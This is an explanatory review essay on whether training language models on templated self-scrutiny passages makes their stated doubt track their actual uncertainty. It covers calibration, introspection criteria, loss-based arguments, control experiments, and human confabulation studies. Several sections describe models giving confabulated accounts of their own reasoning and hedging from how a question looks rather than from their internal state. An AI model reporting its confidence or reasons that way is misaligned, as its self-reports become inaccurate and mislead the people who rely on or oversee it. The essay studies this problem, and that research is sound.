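# Does training a language model on templated self-scrutiny make its self-reports faithful?

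## What is being asked, and the terms it needs

A language model is a program that continues text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that companies have trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks. They often give wrong answers in the same confident tone as right ones, and researchers have tried several ways of making them express doubt. One is to train the model on passages in which an assistant asks what supports its answer, how sure it is, and what else could be true. A self-scrutiny narrative is a passage of this kind, usually synthetic and built on a fixed pattern. A model trained on enough of them will write similar passages about its own answers. It is harder to tell whether the doubt in those passages follows the model's actual uncertainty or the model has only learned to imitate self-examination, because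 the text can look the same either way.

Take a question from SimpleQA, a collection of short factual questions with known answers: how old was the pianist Ken Noda when President Reagan and the First Lady invited him to perform at the White House? The answer is 20. A training passage might run like this, with the fixed pattern in italics:

> *My answer is* 20.  
> *What supports this?* I remember a profile of Noda that mentions the invitation.  
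> *How sure am I?* About 70 per cent.  
> *What else could be true?* He may have been 19, or less probably 22.  
> *I would check* a biography *before relying on this.*

The italic words can stay the same in any number of passages, whatever their subject, but the percentage and the alternative ages should change with the model. "About 70 per cent" is wrong for a model that answers 20 every time, and for one that gives a different age each time. The remembered profile is a different kind of claim because it gives a source for the answer, and a model can write a plausible source whether or not any such text shaped what it said. A confabulation is a sincere-sounding account of one's own reasons or states that does not come from access to them.

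### Where the written doubt comes from

Developers mostly train models on such passages by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which adjusts an existing model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make each next token of the example text more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own outputs, a scoring rule grades them, and training makes the high-scoring outputs more probable. SFT needs finished text, so someone or something has to choose the passage's figure of 70 per cent before training.

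Self-scrutiny text for training is often written without measuring anything about the model it is supposed to describe. The largest recent use of synthetic first-person reflection illustrates the procedure, though it concerns values rather than doubt. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) used one model to write short reflections on documents, guided by a written constitution of values. The reflections were inserted into 51.4 million documents, about a tenth of the collection used to train new models. These models followed the constitution better than models trained without the reflections. None of the reflections described a state of the model being trained, which was not yet an assistant when training began. In *Open Character Training* (2025), the model writes 12,000 transcripts in which it reflects on its character or converses with itself, and is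 then trained on them with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Even when a model writes the text itself, it can express doubt about itself without anyone comparing what it wrote with its behaviour.

The doubt expressed in a training text can also be a second model's guess. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) wanted a model to discuss its uncertainty about mathematics problems, but reinforcement learning alone produced generic analyses with little connection to the steps of the solution. They therefore added a short round of supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The model in training solved 500 problems, and DeepSeek-R1, a separate reasoning model, checked each solution step by step and wrote up its verification in the first person, as though the solution were its own. These passages express DeepSeek-R1's doubt about the solution and carry no information about how confident the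 trained model was in its answer. This report uses "generic label" for any training narrative whose expressed doubt came without a measurement of the trained model's uncertainty, so the passages count as generic labels even though each is specific to its solution.

An own-answer label is a training narrative whose expressed doubt is computed by counting repeated answers from the same model that will be trained on it. The choice between the two kinds of label should affect learning because of what the training objective rewards.

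### Ten answers to one question

Models choose tokens partly at random, to a degree that a setting called temperature controls, so the same question can bring different answers. The answers that a model gives over many repetitions, with their frequencies, are its answer distribution. Suppose that in ten attempts at the Noda question it gives 20 seven times, 19 twice and 22 once. Internal uncertainty is the spread of this distribution, and the usual measure of spread is entropy:

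H = −(0.7 log₂ 0.7 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1) ≈ 1.16 bits

Ten identical answers give an entropy of 0 bits, and ten different ones give 3.32 bits. Entropy describes the question as a whole, while the share of one answer describes confidence in that answer. Lower entropy does not always mean a larger share for the leading answer. A 5-5 split has lower entropy (1 bit) than the 7-2-1 case, but its leading answer has a share of 50% rather than 70%.

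"He was 20" and "Noda was twenty at the time" give the same answer, so researchers group responses by meaning before counting them, usually with the help of another model. Ten samples give only a rough estimate of how often an answer occurs. If the true frequency is 0.7, the standard error is about 0.14. The distribution is also specific to the prompt and temperature used. Researchers also look for the matching signal inside the model, either in the probabilities it assigns to tokens or in its activations, the numbers each layer computes as the model processes a text.

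Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, turned such counts into training text. They drew ten answers to each of 5,654 questions and estimated, for every answer, the share of the other nine that did not contradict it. A fixed table converts the share into words, such as "likely" for a share between 0.55 and 0.70 and "certain" for one above 0.90. In the Noda example, an answer of 20 agrees with six of the other nine, or 0.67, so it is followed by "It is likely." An answer of 22 agrees with none, so it is followed by "It is impossible.", and the training text would state an age and then deny it. Another version replaces this plain template with a second model that works the hedge into the sentence.

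Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, also began with ten answers per question, but sorted the questions into five levels, from high confidence to complete uncertainty. They then paired each question with sentences that GPT-5 and three other commercial models had written for its level. For the Noda question, a sentence expressing moderate confidence describes him as "likely 20", and one expressing the lowest confidence uses "a chance". The prompt for these sentences supplied the correct answer, while the level of doubt came from the model in training, so a passage may express doubt about an answer that the model never gave. Eikema and colleagues keep the model's own answer, right or wrong.

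A richer label would describe the whole distribution of answers, as the line about 19 and 22 does in the Noda passage. *Self-reflective Uncertainties* (Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that is 75 per cent sure the main city of France is Paris but might also have answered Toulouse or Marseille. It cites *SaySelf*, an earlier training framework in which GPT-4 summarised several of a model's sampled answers and the model then learned to write such summaries. Kirchhof and colleagues found that even reasoning models struggled to describe their own distributions without that kind of help, but that a model could summarise its answers faithfully if it sampled them first.

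### Right about the world, or right about the model

A model's stated confidence can be accurate in two senses. Factual calibration means that stated confidence matches how often the answers are right, so seven in ten of the answers a model marks "70 per cent" should be correct. Faithful calibration means that stated confidence matches the model's internal uncertainty.

The second idea goes back to *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024), which treats a response as a series of assertions, each made with some degree of decisiveness. In a reply that calls Barack Obama an American politician and adds "I think he was born in 1961, but I'm not sure", the first assertion is decisive and the second is not. The response is faithful if the decisiveness of each assertion matches the model's confidence in it. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers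 to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) gives the score for a response of L sentences as

F = 1 − (1/L) Σ |dec(sₗ) − conf(sₗ)|

where dec is how decisive a sentence sounds and conf is the model's confidence in it, both between 0 and 1. If confidence in "20" is 0.7, a flat "Noda was 20" has a decisiveness of 1 and scores 0.7. "I am about 70 per cent sure that he was 20" scores 1.

The two kinds of calibration differ most clearly when a model is consistently wrong. Suppose it answers 19 ten times out of ten and says it is certain. Its statement of certainty is perfectly faithful even though the answer is false. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, call such cases "honest mistakes" and argue that only more knowledge can correct them.

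Conversely, a model can look well calibrated by the usual test while its statements misrepresent its internal confidence, as Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*. Suppose a model is asked 100 questions, each several times. On 50 of them it gives the same answer every time, and 45 of those answers are right. On the other 50 its answers vary, and 15 are right. If it writes "60 per cent" after every answer, its factual calibration is perfect, because 60 of the 100 answers are right, but the figure misstates its internal uncertainty on both halves of the set.

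A constant report of 60 per cent also fails at discrimination, the ability to separate uncertain cases from certain ones, or likely errors from likely successes. The common measure is AUROC, the probability that a random case of one kind receives a higher score than a random case of the other; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Yona and colleagues put most published values for telling right factual answers from wrong ones between 0.70 and 0.85. They take this as a reason to aim for faithfulness instead. A model may have no internal sign that a belief is false, but it could in principle learn to report the spread of its own answers, because that spread is a fact about the model. This is a reason to think faithful reports are feasible, but it doesn't show that any given training method produces them.

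### Accurate by rote

A report is faithful if it matches the model's state, and grounded if it matches because the state caused it. If a model reports "about 70 per cent" confidence after every question about someone's age, the report will sometimes be accurate, and in those cases it is faithful but not grounded.

Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four conditions for saying that a model has introspective awareness of an internal state. The model's description of the state must be accurate. It must also be grounded, meaning that a different state would have produced a different description. Lindsey's counterexample is a model that correctly calls itself "a transformer-based language model" only because its training included that phrase. The third condition, internality, is that the state's influence on the description must not pass through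 text the model has already written. A model fails this condition if it infers from its own strange replies that someone has manipulated it, since any observer could infer the same from those replies.

The last condition, metacognitive representation, is the most demanding. Suppose an experimenter stimulates the part of a network that favours the word "love" and asks what the model is thinking about. The question leads the model to begin "I am thinking about", and the stimulation makes "love" the next word. The report is accurate and the state caused it, but nothing in the model registered the state before the word appeared. Lindsey requires the model to represent internally that it is in the state, and acknowledges that the paper's experiments, which plant concepts in a model's activations, give only indirect evidence of such a representation.

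Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, use a less demanding standard. They count a self-report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process links the state to the report. They asked a Gemini model for a poem about elephants and an account of how it wrote it. The model claimed to have "read the poem aloud several times", which it could not have done, and they attributed the account to mimicry of human authors. A second case met their standard. A model wrote some text, considered how erratic the text was, and correctly inferred whether its sampling temperature was high or low. The temperature had affected the text, and the text had affected the report. They defend their standard by citing philosophers who hold that people, too, learn about their own minds much as they learn about other people's.

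Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, reply that a causal link between a state and a report of it is not enough for introspection. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping man's temperature, wakes him and shows him the reading, and he correctly reports that he has a fever. The fever helped cause his report, but hardly anyone would call it introspection. They therefore require privileged access, meaning that the model must learn about its state by a process more reliable than any an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. Models' reports of their own sampling temperature fail this test. Four GPT and Gemini models nearly always reported a high temperature after a request for a "crazy" sentence and a low one after a request for a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. Models also judged their own temperature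 no better than other models did from the same text.

Li (2024), in *Introspective Interpretability*, turns the idea into a controlled comparison. A second model gets the same training, the same resources and the first model's inputs and outputs, and the test is whether it explains the first model equally well. Equal resources matter when a model reports its uncertainty, because an outsider can learn the model's answer distribution by asking the same question ten times. A model that states the right percentage in a single reply has done better with fewer queries, unless the outsider could have guessed the percentage from the question alone.

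Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that even privileged access is not enough for introspection. They point out that everything a model does depends on its activations, yet nobody thinks a model introspects when it classifies a film review as positive. A one-line rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever their size passes a threshold would reliably report on an internal state without monitoring anything. Like Lindsey, they require a representation of the state as such.

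Someone deciding whether to rely on "about 70 per cent" can ignore that last requirement, because a threshold rule that turned real uncertainty into the right percentage would work just as well. They do need grounding, because an ungrounded report is right only by coincidence and will fail when the coincidence ends. Privileged access is a stricter claim, most useful as a check that the model is not inferring the difficulty from the question.

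### What each answer predicts

Two hypotheses are then in competition. On one, training on self-scrutiny narratives connects the words of doubt to the model's internal uncertainty. On the other, the model learns what such passages look like and fills the slots with whatever usually stands there. They predict different results:

| Test | If the doubt tracks internal uncertainty | If only the wording was learned |
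|---|---|---|
| Two questions look equally hard, but the model answers only one consistently | Less doubt about that one | Similar doubt about both |
| Later training teaches the model a missing fact, with no new narratives | Stated doubt falls as the answers converge | Stated doubt stays where it was |
| An experimenter changes the activations that carry uncertainty and leaves the question alone | Stated doubt shifts accordingly | No systematic shift |
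| A second model with the same training predicts the first model's uncertainty | It does worse than the first model's own report | It does as well |

The table omits fluency because both hypotheses predict it. A good score for faithful calibration is also weaker evidence than it seems. Yona and colleagues describe a model that has learned to hedge whenever a question contains a rare name. Models know less about obscure people, so their answers about them vary more. The hedges would therefore match internal uncertainty on most ordinary test sets, even if the model never used its internal state to produce them. A question about an obscure person the model happened to know well would reveal the problem, because the model would hedge despite having little uncertainty.

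Lines within one passage may also differ in faithfulness. In the Noda example, the 70 per cent could follow the answer distribution closely even if the profile the model claims to remember never existed.

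## What the training objective rewards

Supervised fine-tuning scores a model by the probability it gives to each token of a training passage. For a passage of T tokens the loss, known as cross-entropy, is

L = −Σₜ log₂ p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where x is the prompt, yₜ is the token at position t, and p is the model's probability for that token given everything before it. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. A token with probability 1 costs nothing, one with probability ½ costs 1 bit, and one with probability 1/10 costs 3.32 bits. Training lowers the total over all passages.

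The fixed questions in the Noda passage soon add almost nothing to the loss, because the same words appear in the same places every time. The remaining loss comes from the slots for the age, the percentage, the alternatives and the remembered profile. The formula treats "70" in the percentage slot like any other token. It has no term that compares the figure with the model's answer distribution, so training can link the two only if the link is in the labels.

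### The best guess at a label

Suppose that a fraction q of the training passages that look alike to the model express doubt, and that the model gives doubt a probability p. Its average loss on that decision is

H(q) + D(q‖p)

H(q), the entropy of the labels, does not depend on the model. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise. The loss is therefore lowest when the model generates expressions of doubt exactly as often as they appear in the passages.

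In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) start from the same identity and conclude that supervised fine-tuning tends to make a model's probabilities well calibrated, as long as the training data represent the task. In their experiments, it cut the calibration error of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, from 0.163 to 0.034. The condition on the data matters here because a model trained on generic labels becomes calibrated to how often the writer of the narratives expressed doubt.

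Passages "look alike" or different depending on what the model can use to tell them apart. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define the lowest achievable loss with that in mind:

H_V(Y | X) = inf_{f∈V} E[−log f[x](y)]

Y is the label, X is the information supplied, and V is the set of allowed predictors, such as all parameter settings of a given network. If X is independent of Y, supplying X provably does not lower the minimum expected loss achievable with V. So if the writer of the narratives placed doubt without regard to the model's state, consulting that state does not help the model reduce this loss.

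The restriction to V is needed because a model's uncertainty adds no information in the ordinary sense. An observer with a copy of the model and unlimited computing power could work it out from the question. Xu and colleagues give the example of encrypted messages, which in principle contain the sender's plans but are useless to anyone who cannot decrypt them. A small classifier that sees only the wording of a question similarly has little access to the model's uncertainty, while the model has already done the computation in the course of answering.

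### One hundred questions

Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions consistently and 40 inconsistently, and three developers each prepare one training narrative per question. The first developer adds doubt to 40 narratives picked at random. The second samples the model's answers and adds doubt to the narratives for the 40 questions it answers inconsistently. The third has a separate model write the narratives, and that model expresses doubt whenever a question looks hard.

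Suppose also that how hard a question looks predicts fairly well whether it is inconsistent. Of the 40 inconsistent questions, 32 look hard, and of the 60 consistent ones, 48 look easy, so the prediction is correct for 80% of each group. In total, 44 questions look hard, 32 of them inconsistent and 12 consistent.

With random doubt, the lowest possible loss is −(0.4 log₂ 0.4 + 0.6 log₂ 0.6) ≈ 0.97 bits per decision, whatever the model consults. With doubt on the inconsistent 40, a model that can use its own state can reach zero. A model that can use only the look of the question finds doubt in 32 of the 44 hard-looking cases and 8 of the 56 easy-looking ones, which leaves

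0.44 × H(32/44) + 0.56 × H(8/56) ≈ 0.44 × 0.845 + 0.56 × 0.592 ≈ 0.70 bits

| Narratives that express doubt | What the trained model uses | Lowest loss (bits) | How often it expresses doubt | Discrimination (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 at random | Nothing helps | 0.97 | 40% | 0.5 |
| 40 with inconsistent answers | Its own state | 0 | 40% | 1 |
| 40 with inconsistent answers | The look of the question | 0.70 | 40% | 0.8 |
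| 44 with hard-looking questions | The look of the question | 0 | 44% | 0.8 |

Discrimination here means how well the probability a model gives to doubt separates inconsistent questions from consistent ones. The models with random doubt and with perfectly placed doubt hedge equally often, so a developer who only counts hedges cannot tell them apart. The count also depends on the temperature, and the 40% in the top row assumes a temperature of 1. At temperature 0, a model always writes the likelier option, so the same model would never express doubt.

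Most generic narratives are probably closer to the bottom row than the top one, since few writers place doubt at random. Once the model has learned which questions look hard, using information about its own state cannot lower the loss further. Its doubt still separates inconsistent from consistent answers with an AUROC of 0.8. Like the model that hedges at every rare name, it can express doubt based on the question alone, without using information about its own state.

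These minimums describe average loss over all questions, including new ones. On the training questions, a large network can reach a lower loss by memorising which passage contained which label. This is easier when there are few questions. Tao and colleagues built their 8,000 training pairs from 200 questions, so a model could fit the level of doubt in every pair by memorising 200 levels, one per question. A low training loss is therefore poor evidence that the model has learned to consult its internal state.

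### What the labels leave open

Own-answer labels reward the use of internal state, but only for what it adds beyond question difficulty. In the example, surface cues in the question account for the first 0.27 bits of the reward, and internal state accounts for the other 0.70. Internal state would account for less if the cues were more predictive.

Cues in a question can be good predictors of a model's performance. In *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) used a text encoder with 22.7 million parameters to predict whether LLaMA-3-8B, a model several hundred times larger, would answer a question correctly. The encoder saw only the question, and it reached an AUROC between 0.67 and 0.83 across six datasets. Some of its success came from subject matter, because a model may be strong in science and weak in history,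 and some came from the form of the question, because anyone can guess a yes-or-no answer half the time. Seo and colleagues predicted correctness rather than consistency, but topic and form could help predict consistency in the same way.

Even when a label is computed from a model's own activations, it can be predicted without examining them. Singh and colleagues re-examined an experiment in which models had to predict how strongly their activations favoured a remembered fact over a contradictory one in the prompt. A simple classifier that saw only the names involved, such as "France" and "Rome", did at least as well as the models.

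The loss argument is also limited in the other direction, because it identifies what training rewards, but a model may end up using something else that fits the labels nearly as well. Language models often have an internal signal of uncertainty before any such training. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, tested Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, before fine-tuning it. A classifier that read the model's middle-layer activations separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.837, compared with only 0.554 for the model's stated confidence.

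Training on generic labels could accidentally connect such a signal to the words of doubt. In the bottom row of the table, a model that used only its own uncertainty would cut its loss from 0.99 bits to 0.72, because hard-looking questions are mostly the ones it answers inconsistently. Using how hard the question looks would lower the loss further, but training isn't guaranteed to find that solution, or to drop the internal signal if it does. If the labels expressed doubt purely at random, a model that tied doubt to its internal state would have a higher loss. Models can also learn more about themselves than their labels contain. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) found that models trained only on their most likely responses also reflected the frequency of their other responses.

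### Doubt before the answer and doubt after it

Each token depends only on the ones before it, so a narrative can change the answer only if it comes before the answer.

Suppose the training passages for the Noda question attach a separate phrase to each age: "likely" to 20, "unlikely" to 19 and "very unlikely" to 22. If the phrase comes last, a model that has just written 22 can learn to add "very unlikely". If the phrase comes first, the model has to choose it before giving an age. The lowest loss for phrase and age together is 1.16 bits in either order, since each determines the other. But when the phrase comes first, the model can reach that loss by picking a phrase at random, in the proportions 7-2-1, and then writing the age that goes with it, so the two would always agree.

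When a model states its doubt before answering, the training label for that doubt can also become outdated. Developers usually base the label on the distribution of answers the model gives when asked the question alone. If the model then learns to deliberate about its doubt before answering, the deliberation may make its answers more or less consistent, in which case the label no longer describes the trained model. The developer would have to sample answers again with the deliberation included.

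Having the model express doubt after it answers avoids both difficulties, but the model can then read its own answer, as any outsider can. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict whether each of the two would correctly answer questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. When the answers were visible, Qwen predicted Llama's correctness better than Llama did, which they attribute to Qwen's greater knowledge of the subjects. When the answers were hidden, Qwen was only slightly more accurate, at 78.2% against Llama's 77.6%. Seo and colleagues test only predictions made before the answer, because they regard judging a visible answer as closer to reading comprehension than to self-awareness.

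Even a visible answer does not show how spread out the model's answer distribution is. Shi, Zhang and Ye (2026), in *SAGE*, compare a model that gives answers A to D with probabilities 0.90, 0.04, 0.03 and 0.03 with one whose probabilities are 0.30, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.20. Either model may answer A, though the entropies are about 0.63 and 1.99 bits. Shi and colleagues conclude that supervised fine-tuning on single responses cannot determine how much doubt is right. This is true if the doubt in the label comes from that single response. A label computed from twenty responses, as theirs are, reflects the spread, and the loss then rewards a model for predicting it.

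When a model writes its doubt after its answer, the doubt can't affect that answer, but training on the doubt can still change later answers because the same parameters produce both. Cacioli placed the confidence after the answer, and the model's accuracy still fell from 57.2% to 49.7%. Shi and colleagues apply their training signal only to the words that express uncertainty, so the signal doesn't train the answer directly, but it still changes parameters that the answer depends on.

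### Shuffled labels

The simplest control for learned wording is to train a second copy of the model on the same passages, but with the expressions of doubt shuffled at random among the questions. This keeps the format, the answers and the overall amount of doubt the same, and removes only the link between doubt and question. If the second copy does as well as the original, that link did not contribute to the original's performance.

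Cacioli ran this control on Gemma 3 4B. The model answered each of 2,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA ten times, and the number of correct answers set the confidence in the label, from 5% for none to 95% for ten. Ten identical wrong answers were therefore labelled as low confidence, so the labels reflect accuracy more than how much the answers varied. On 1,000 new questions, the model trained on real labels separated its right answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.774, while the model trained on shuffled labels scored 0.501, or chance. Both models had memorised their labels equally well, reaching about the same final training loss of 0.11.

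An earlier version of the experiment failed. To avoid training on false answers, Cacioli kept only questions whose most common answer was correct. That left 1,107 questions, 963 of them with the top label of 95%, and the trained model gave almost every answer high confidence. Its AUROC fell to 0.509. Cacioli had registered this version in advance and removed the filter only after seeing the result, so the later success is exploratory. It also comes from one model and one training run, and that model's confidence figures were nearly all 5% or 95%.

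The shuffled control shows that the real labels taught the model something that carries over to new questions, but this may not be information about the model's internal state. Cacioli acknowledges that the model may have learned surface features of questions it always gets right or always gets wrong, and 0.774 is within the range that Seo and colleagues' small encoder reached on other datasets without access to the model it was judging.

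Singh and colleagues tested whether a model that predicts facts about its activations uses the activations themselves or the meaning of the text. They examined an experiment in which a classifier divided a Llama model's activations into two classes, and the model had to predict the class of new texts from examples in its prompt. They randomised the labels used to build the classifier, so the meaning of a text no longer revealed its class. The classes still depended on the activations, so a model with access to its activations could in principle have predicted them. Accuracy fell almost to the level of always guessing the more common class. However, the models learned only from examples in a prompt, and fine-tuning might have taught them more.

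### An outside observer

Binder and colleagues tested for privileged access by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 70B to predict properties of its own responses, such as the second character, and fine-tuning GPT-4o on the same number of examples of Llama's behaviour. On new kinds of task, Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. General ability does not explain the gap, because GPT-4o was the stronger model overall and also beat Llama at predicting GPT-4o. More data did not close the gap either, as GPT-4o's accuracy levelled off at 35.2%.

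Applying this design to doubt requires an observer that has seen the same questions and labels. Its score estimates how well question difficulty alone predicts the labels. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) explains why subtracting that score from the model's own, as Seo and colleagues do with their encoder, can mislead. A signal that registers only the exceptions, such as the obscure pianist a model happens to know well, could predict less overall than question difficulty does and still add information to it. Hewitt and colleagues therefore train one predictor on the baseline information alone and another on the baseline and the internal signal together, and compare the two. In the 100-question example, this comparison gives 0.70 − 0 = 0.70 bits for the model's state.

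A poor choice of questions can also hide an advantage. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to predict a model's correctness from its own activations or from those of another model reading the same question. Across whole test sets, a model's own activations gave no reliable advantage. But the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions, so a signal of one model's correctness usually predicted the other's too. When only one model was right, a model's own activations were better predictors on factual questions, by at most 0.034 AUROC averaged over layers, but not on mathematics questions.

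Results with written predictions and explanations also differ by task. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), an analyst model predicted another model's behaviour better than that model did itself when both had the same record of its past behaviour, with correlations of 0.28 and 0.19. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that models' own explanations were more useful for predicting what they would do next than explanations from other models that had given the same answer. An observer that matches a model on one kind of report may therefore do worse on another, so reports of doubt need their own comparison between model and observer.

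### New topics

Testing on new questions from familiar topics prevents a model from succeeding by memorising labels, but the model can still apply a learned rule, such as doubting its answers to history questions. Such a rule is much less useful on unfamiliar topics. On ParaRel, a set of short factual questions grouped by the kind of fact they ask for, Seo and colleagues' encoder, which saw only the question, scored 0.826 when training and test questions shared topics and 0.576 when they did not. The score of a classifier with access to LLaMA's activations also fell, from 0.888 to 0.703, but its lead over the encoder grew from about 6 points to 13. A sharp drop on new topics can therefore occur even as the model's own state contributes more to the score.

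Cacioli's results show why the control still needs to be paired with an observer. The model's AUROC on MMLU, which was absent from training, was 0.616, up from 0.535 before fine-tuning but well below its 0.774 on trivia. The shuffled copy scored 0.523, but only 66 of its 498 responses were in a form Cacioli could grade. The encoder's 0.576 on ParaRel also suggests that some cues carry over to new topics, and a model could have used them to score slightly above chance.

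## What people do when asked for their reasons

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) compared people's explanations of their own behaviour with outside observers' guesses. They used the comparison to argue that people usually don't consult any memory of what caused their behaviour, but judge what would plausibly cause it, as a stranger would. The judgement feels to them like introspection. On this view, someone can explain an action fluently, sincerely and sometimes correctly without having observed its causes.

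### Reasons that match an observer's guess

In one of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments, 81 students memorised a list of word pairs and then took a word-association test. The researchers chose some pairs to prompt particular answers. They expected "ocean-moon", for example, to make students more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. The pairs doubled the frequency of the expected answers, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students still remembered nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave them as reasons for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mothers used it, or that they liked the box. When the researchers asked directly about the pairs, about a third of the students said the words had probably had an effect, but these reports did not match the real effects. For some answers, nobody reported an influence. For others, the number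 of students who reported one was more than twice the number the pairs had probably affected.

In another experiment, 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was of the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked.

People also reported influences that had no effect. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Cutting a passage about the baby's messy crib made no detectable difference to the extract's emotional impact, but 86% of the students who had read the passage said it increased the impact. Students who read the shortened version and saw the passage only afterwards predicted almost exactly the effect that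 the others reported.

An experiment by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows gives the most direct comparison with observers. Women read a long application for a job as a counsellor at a crisis centre. The researchers varied five details: whether the applicant was attractive, whether she had excellent academic credentials, whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, whether she had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers rated her on four qualities and then said how each detail had affected each rating. Observers who had not seen the application answered the same questions from one-line descriptions of the details.

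| Rating of the applicant | Correlation of readers' reports with the real effects | Correlation of readers' reports with observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy towards clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| How much the reader liked her | −0.31 | 0.89 |

The readers were accurate only about intelligence, and there the observers were just as accurate, with a correlation of 0.98. Nisbett and Wilson argued that everyone in a culture learns what is supposed to indicate intelligence, so readers and observers applied the same rule, which happened to be right. They proposed that a correct report should count as awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's. Song and colleagues apply a similar standard, privileged access, to language models.

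### What the match leaves open

The agreement with observers is weaker evidence than it seems from the correlations. Each correlation compares only five pairs of averages, one pair for each detail of the application. Each reader saw only one version, so the experiment could measure how a detail affected the group but not how it affected any one person. Readers' reports could share a common error and still reflect real differences between readers. For example, a reader who was put off more than most by the spilled coffee might also have reported a stronger effect, and the averages would hide this.

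Agreement between readers and observers is also weaker evidence of a common source when both are right. A reader who could observe her own reasoning about intelligence would still have agreed with an observer who knew the usual rule. The shared errors in the other three rows are better evidence, because two independent methods would be less likely to produce the same mistakes.

Some of the explanations that looked wrong may have been partly right. Only 20% of students gave the expected answers even after memorising the word pairs, so a mother's choice of detergent could well have contributed. Nisbett and Wilson concede that the factors they manipulated may often have been only one of several causes, and that shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. They also chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about what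 would influence people were no better than the participants' reports.

Nisbett and Wilson asked people about causes seconds or minutes after the event. They accept that people might do better if an experimenter interrupted them mid-decision or coached them in introspection. Ericsson and Simon drew a more favourable conclusion about self-reports in general. In 1984 they called verbal reports "a rich source of data, combinable with other data", a verdict that *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend* sets beside Nisbett and Wilson's.

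The best evidence for accurate self-report in Nisbett and Wilson's review comes from studies of clinical psychologists and stockbrokers. Researchers had asked them to make a series of diagnoses or assessments of shares, inferred from those judgements how much weight each person gave each indicator, and compared the results with the weights the person claimed to use. An earlier review had emphasised the discrepancies, but Nisbett and Wilson pointed out that almost all the studies found some agreement. They attributed this agreement to professional training, since someone who has learned a rule for weighing indicators can recite it without observing how they judged. They suggested also asking people for their weights before they see any cases, or for the weights a colleague would use, and counting only the extra accuracy of the ordinary self-report as self-knowledge. Experiments that train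 models to report how they weigh indicators need a similar control.

Nisbett and Wilson held that people know what they are attending to and what they currently sense, and know their own emotions, evaluations and plans better than observers do. They doubted that people have similar knowledge of the processes that produce their judgements and choices. In a self-scrutiny narrative, "What supports this?" is about what produced the answer, the kind of question their participants answered badly, whereas "How sure am I?" is about a present state, which a person could know without knowing its cause. This difference is a reason to test the two lines of a model's narrative separately.

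### Defending a choice one did not make

The idea that people explain decisions whose causes they cannot observe also comes partly from research on split-brain patients, in whom surgeons have cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain. Researchers later extended the idea to people without such surgery, as *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* notes. This extension requires a case in which a healthy person's explanation can be shown to be wrong.

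Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, used a card trick to create such cases. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons. On three of the 15 trials, the experimenter secretly handed over the other photograph. Participants noticed immediately on 46 of 354 such trials, or 13%. Including detections that emerged in interviews afterwards, the total was at most 26%.

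On most of the remaining trials, people gave reasons for a choice they had not made. Some of these reasons cannot have produced the choice, because they mentioned features that only the substituted face had. For example, someone who had picked a blonde woman said he chose her for her dark hair. Other reasons must have come from the original choice, such as praise for a smile when the woman in the substituted photograph looked solemn. Many were too general to classify, such as "a nice face", which could describe either woman.

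Raters who did not know which photographs the experimenter had swapped scored the explanations for emotion, detail and certainty. On all three, explanations of swapped photographs were indistinguishable from explanations of real choices. Johansson and colleagues consider whether people also invent their explanations of real choices. The similarity doesn't establish that they do, because true and invented explanations can sound alike, and the method can't identify an invented explanation when people receive the photograph they chose. The similarity does show that detail and certainty are poor evidence that an explanation is true.

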